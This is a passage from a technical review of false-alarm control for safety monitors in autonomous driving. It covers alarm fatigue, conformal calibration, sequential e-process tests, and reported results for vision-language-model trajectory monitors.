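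If alarms go to a person instead of the brakes, frequent false ones tend to cause alarm fatigue, in which the person responds more slowly or stops responding. At the 7% precision calculated above, a safety driver would see about 12 false alarms for every right one. A remote operator responsible for ten cars, each with 29 false alarms an hour, would receive a false alarm about every 12 seconds. That leaves too little time to examine a scene and decide, so the operator would probably start dismissing alarms by habit.

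The Tesla drivers' response shows how such a habit could become dangerous. Pressing the accelerator is the right reaction when the car brakes for a shadow, but a driver who has done it 20 times may do it again when the car brakes for a child. No one has measured how safety drivers or remote operators react to repeated alarms from a rationale monitor, so the cost of alarm fatigue in the threshold formula is a guess.

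### Can calibration limit false alarms?

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. An engineer collects the monitor's suspicion scores for, say, 99 sound rationales and uses the 95th smallest as the threshold. A new sound rationale's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. The guarantee holds for any scoring method, even a poor one, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that the new case must resemble the calibration cases as closely as they resemble one another.

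A 5% limit per check still allows 1,800 false alarms an hour. A limit for a whole drive would be more useful, and *In-Ride Alcohol-Impairment Detection in E-Scooterists with False-Alarm Control* (2026) shows how to get one. Its method records only the highest score from each sober ride and calibrates the threshold on those peaks. A sober ride contains a false alarm exactly when its peak exceeds the threshold, so the guarantee covers the whole ride. It holds however correlated the frames within a ride are, as long as the rides are exchangeable.

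For a driving monitor, limiting false alarms to 1% of drives would take at least 99 calibration drives, and someone would have to confirm that every rationale in them was sound. Because the threshold has to exceed the score at nearly every drive's worst moment, the monitor would probably miss many real errors.

Sequential tests are another approach. Repeating an ordinary statistical test until it gives a significant result inflates the rate of false findings, as *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains. The paper instead uses a running score, called an e-process, that accumulates evidence across frames. If nothing is wrong, a score that starts at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the monitor checks it.

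Researchers have applied related guarantees to robots and cars, but not to driving rationales. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) limits the chance of a false alarm during a robot's successful run if new runs resemble the calibration runs, which they may not on an unfamiliar task. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) calibrates over whole driving sessions to account for correlation between frames, but its guarantee covers the car's safety clearance, not false alarms.

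Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) report the closest test on a driving monitor in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They drew the planned trajectory on the front-camera image and had a vision-language model judge whether it would cause a collision within 2.5 seconds. They calibrated the monitor to miss at most 10% of colliding trajectories. The full method gives more weight to calibration scenes that resemble the current one, while the simpler version uses the same threshold for every scene.

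| Monitor | Colliding trajectories flagged | Safe trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, uncalibrated | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Same, one threshold for all scenes | 77.5% | 27.7% |
| Same, full method | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, uncalibrated | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Same, one threshold for all scenes | 80.5% | 30.4% |
| Same, full method | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The full method came close to its target of flagging 90% of unsafe trajectories, but it also flagged about half of the safe ones. In the simulator, where 16% of the test frames led to a collision, about a quarter of the alarms were correct. If only 1% of frames led to a collision, about 2% of the alarms would be correct.

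The versions with one threshold are also guaranteed in theory to catch 90%, but they caught only 77.5% and 80.5%, which shows how far detection can fall when exchangeability fails. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that their frames are correlated and that the test scenarios differ from the calibration ones. The 40,455 frames come from only 30 scenarios, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated frames would.

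Their method could also limit false alarms, because it calibrates the labels "safe" and "unsafe" separately and can assign either, both or neither. It now raises an alarm whenever it assigns "unsafe". If it raised one only when it did not assign "safe", it would flag at most 10% of safe trajectories, under the same assumptions. About a third of frames got both labels, and Marques and colleagues suggest a separate response for these. Slowing down gently would be sensible.

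Calibration also failed to transfer in a test by Yu and colleagues. They adapted SelfOracle, which raises an alarm when a camera image looks unusual, and set its threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary frames. On their benchmark, one version flagged 16 of the 91 safe trajectories (18%). The calibration images came from replayed drives, but the simulator's images develop visual faults when the car leaves the recorded path, which may have triggered some of the alarms. A threshold set on one fleet's recordings could similarly fail after a camera upgrade or a move to another city.

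Changing a threshold trades false alarms against misses, but better evidence can reduce both. In closed-loop simulation, Pham Cong and colleagues' planner probing reduced needless hard braking from 4.25 to 3.07 occurrences per run and missed braking from 0.44 to 0.28 episodes per run, compared with using only the low-resolution image. The remaining rate of needless hard braking is still far too high for a car with passengers.
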